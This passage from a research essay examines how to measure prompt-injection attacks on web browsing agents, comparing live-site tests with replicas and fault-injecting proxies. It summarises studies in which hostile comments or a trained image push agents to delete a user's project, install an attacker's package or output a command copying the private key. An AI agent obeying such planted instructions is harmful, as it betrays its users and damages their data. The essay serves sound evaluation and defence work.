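An injection test needs the date and time of every run. If a moderator deletes the comment on Tuesday afternoon, readers need to know how many of each agent's runs came earlier. The study should also give:

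- the region, the type of network (such as home or data centre), and any company that hosted the browser;
- whether the agent was logged in, and the account's age, history and subscriptions;
- the versions of the browser, the agent and the model, with any settings that the researchers changed;
- the number of runs planned, started, repeated and excluded for each agent, and the number with each outcome code.

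The choice of browser host can greatly affect how many attempts a study loses. While generating training data, Awadallah and colleagues lost 75% of their attempts at single-item shopping tasks to errors. In another batch, they used Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for developers, and lost 55%. The tasks in the two batches may have differed, so the host may not explain the whole gap.

Readers also need a list of the sites the researchers left out. Xu and colleagues started with 139 websites and dropped 31 that blocked automated visitors or required a login. Excluding such sites makes sense in a test of skill, because an agent can't show its ability on a site it can't enter. In an injection test, the same rule could exclude many of the forums and shops where strangers can post, so the study would not measure how agents respond to injections there.

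Publishing the exact injection helps other researchers, but it also lets moderators and companies block that text. Xu and colleagues keep 228 of their 420 tasks private for a similar reason, since future models could train on published tasks. Researchers could likewise publish some of their injections and save the rest for a later test.

### Why did Operator score 68.6% instead of 87%?

*Emergence WebVoyager* shows how incomplete reporting complicates even tests without an attacker. It compares 11 evaluations that used the older WebVoyager benchmark. Three counted a CAPTCHA as the agent's failure, and the other eight didn't say how they handled CAPTCHAs. Four used all 643 tasks, while three reported dropping 3, 8 and 55 tasks respectively. Another three dropped an unknown number, and one didn't say how many tasks it used.

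The researchers then tested Operator on their revised benchmark of 535 tasks. Operator completed 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. CAPTCHAs and outages are unlikely to explain the gap, because the new rules let a person solve the CAPTCHAs and allowed repeats after outages. These rules should have raised the score, unless OpenAI's were even more generous.

Several other changes could have lowered Operator's score. For example, the researchers replaced about 15% of the original tasks with harder ones because they judged that a model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. If Operator had completed all the easy tasks and failed every replacement, this change alone would have cut its score from 87% to about 72%. The real effect was probably smaller, since Operator is unlikely to have failed every replacement.

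The new tasks also name the website that the agent must use. An agent that can't find a lasagne recipe on Allrecipes now fails even if it finds a good one elsewhere. Dates are always a fixed number of days ahead, whereas OpenAI's choice of dates is unknown. OpenAI also removed an unknown number of tasks, which may have been difficult.

Grading may also have contributed to the 18-point gap. People graded the new test, and OpenAI's grading method is unknown. Fara-7B's results suggest how much the choice of grader can matter. An AI judge gave Fara-7B 73.5% on an updated WebVoyager, but human graders hired for a separate run of the same tasks gave it 62%. A similar difference for Operator would account for more than half of the gap.

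Finally, the two tests took place at different times, so Operator and the websites may have changed. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much live websites interfere with an agent.

### Removing the losses

Researchers who mainly want to know how an agent responds to an injection can avoid most of these losses instead of counting them. They can alter search results before the agent receives them, as the Cornell Tech team did, or control the page itself, as others do.

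Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 attacker goals for *WASP*'s replicas of GitLab and Reddit, such as deleting the user's project. They combined each goal with two ordinary tasks and two styles of injection to make 84 tests. The test software tells each agent which page to open, but some agents may not have reached it. In the clean tests, the Claude agents often lost their starting address after signing in and browsed the site until they ran out of actions.

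Liu and colleagues put their attack on two sites they controlled. One was their own site on GitHub Pages, GitHub's public hosting service, and the other was a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. They used an image instead of written instructions and trained it to make a model produce a particular command, such as one that copies the user's private key. They trained a separate version for each of five openly available models, which an attacker could not do in the same way against a closed commercial model.

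Controlling the page removes losses on the web, but an attack can still fail inside the agent. Of 600 runs, the model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%. No moderator or bot filter caused this drop.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, also removed the need for agents to navigate. They used replicas and scripted actions to place each agent directly at the injected text, then restored the whole system to a saved state after every test. Their injections asked for apparently minor actions, such as starring the attacker's project or installing a package. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry out the requested action, even if it didn't finish.

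| Possible loss | *WASP* | *AgentHijack* | *Invisible Ink Threats* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator removes the injection | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The page changes between runs | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A bot check stops the agent | Removed | Removed on the local copy, unlikely on GitHub Pages | Removed |
| The agent doesn't reach the page | Mostly removed | Possible, but logged | Removed |
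| The agent's input leaves out the injection | Possible | Possible, but logged | Possible |
| The agent can't finish the attack | Possible, but scored separately | Possible, but scored separately | Doesn't affect the score |

The success rates from these tests measure different things. If an agent tries to install the attacker's package but clicks the wrong button, the attack would count as a success in *Invisible Ink Threats* but as a failure in *WASP*'s main score. *WASP*'s second score counts every hijacked agent, so it is closer to the measure in *Invisible Ink Threats*. For o1, the main score was 16.7% and the second was 85.7%.

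### What does control cost?

Replicas take a lot of work and still contain mistakes. For *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reused the replicas from a benchmark called WebArena, but still spent more than 300 hours writing 532 tedious tasks, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. They also reviewed WebArena's own tasks and found that about 20% had annotation errors or unreliable scoring. WebArena's replica of a map site stopped returning search results in April 2025, so a replica can change too if nobody maintains it.

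Some commercial agents can't use replicas. Miyai and colleagues tried to test Operator, but it could not establish a secure connection to their sandbox. Replicas usually have only one design, although *TimeWarp* has six for each site.

The biggest drawback of a replica is that it may not predict what happens on real websites. Miyai and colleagues examined this for ordinary tasks by writing another 70 for real sites. The table shows the percentage that each model completed.

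| Where the tasks were | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas (532 tasks) | 48.3 | 36.8 | 3.4 |
| Real sites (70 different tasks) | 31.4 | 24.3 | 5.7 |

The order of the three models stayed the same, which is weak evidence that replicas can be used to compare skill. On real sites, GPT-5 completed 22 tasks and Gemini completed 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We also can't attribute GPT-5's 17-point drop to the live web, because the real tasks were different and may have been harder for it. However, Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made answers difficult to check.

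The results are even weaker evidence about injections, because none of the tasks contained one. A model that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily read more injections. On the forum replica, GPT-5 completed more tasks than Gemini, but Gemini reached the page the task required more often (89.5% against 82.9%). Gemini would therefore probably have encountered an injection on those pages more often.

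An agent's skill also doesn't reliably predict whether it will obey an injection it has read. GPT-4o was by far the weakest of the three models that Miyai and colleagues tested on real sites. When Liao and colleagues placed agents directly at an injection, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 66% of cases, the highest rate of any agent tested. In their later test, the most capable agent, Opus 4.6, recognised half of the attacks.

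To test whether injection results carry over from a replica to a live site, researchers would have to put the same injection on a real page and a close replica, then run the same agents on both during the same period. If an agent obeyed the injection in 60% of the runs in which it read the text on each page, the replica would be a good guide to how that agent responds to that text. It would still not show how often the agent reads such text on the real site. The live tests on Reddit and GitHub had no matching replica.

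### Adding losses on purpose

Researchers can also make a controlled test more realistic by adding faults themselves. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) does this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts the site's response, can change or delay it, then re-encrypts it and sends it to the agent. Researchers can choose the type of fault and when it occurs, such as the first time an agent opens a certain page, without altering the agent or the website.

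The tests covered three types of fault. A network error delayed the page by ten seconds and then showed an error message. A server error returned the standard code for an internal failure. The third fault delayed the page's scripts, so that some buttons or images didn't work. A person would usually reload the page in all three cases.

Kara and colleagues added these faults to WebArena, a set of replicas called REAL, and the live sites in WebVoyager. They used a different agent for each benchmark, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed, including in tests where the researchers told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

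| Test | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41 |

Many agents gave up when a reload might have been enough. On WebArena, a network error reduced the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The WebVoyager agent did better with server errors because its software sent it to Google when a page failed, where it could continue. Telling the agent to refresh apparently restored its score almost completely, although the paper's text reports a much smaller gain for server errors than its table. Delayed scripts made little difference on the live sites, where each page loads many scripts and the proxy delayed only five per task.

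In the control, shown in the first row, the agents did about as well with the proxy as without it, so the proxy itself did not cause the drop. It made runs about 10% longer.

Kara and colleagues' method would suit a test that combines these faults with injections, though they did not run one. Suppose an agent on a replica normally reads a hostile comment in 90 of 100 runs and obeys it in 54. When the test is repeated with a server error the first time the agent opens the thread, it reads the comment in only 40 runs and obeys it in 24. The overall attack success rate falls from 54% to 24% because the agent reads the comment less often, but the conditional rate, the share of those readings in which it obeys, is still 60%.

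If the conditional rate also changed by more than chance would explain, the runs that got past the fault would not be typical of all the runs. For example, the agent might reload the page only when the user's task is urgent, and might be more obedient in those runs. Researchers can check this on a replica by running the same tasks with and without the fault. They can't check it on a live site, because they don't know what the agent would have done in the runs the site blocked.

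Planned faults can also test the outcome codes. Researchers know which runs had a server error, so they can count how many of those they wrongly recorded as refusals. A proxy could also imitate moderation by deleting the comment from the page in a random half of the runs, or a bot filter by returning a challenge page. Kara and colleagues did not try either. To estimate real-world risk, researchers would also need to know how often each fault occurs on real sites.

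A proxy is less suitable for live injection tests. The website sees the proxy's encrypted connection instead of the browser's, and some sites use details of the connection to recognise bots, so the proxy could cause some of the blocked visits that researchers are using it to study. Researchers can test for this by running the agent on the same sites with and without the proxy and comparing how often the agent meets a bot check.
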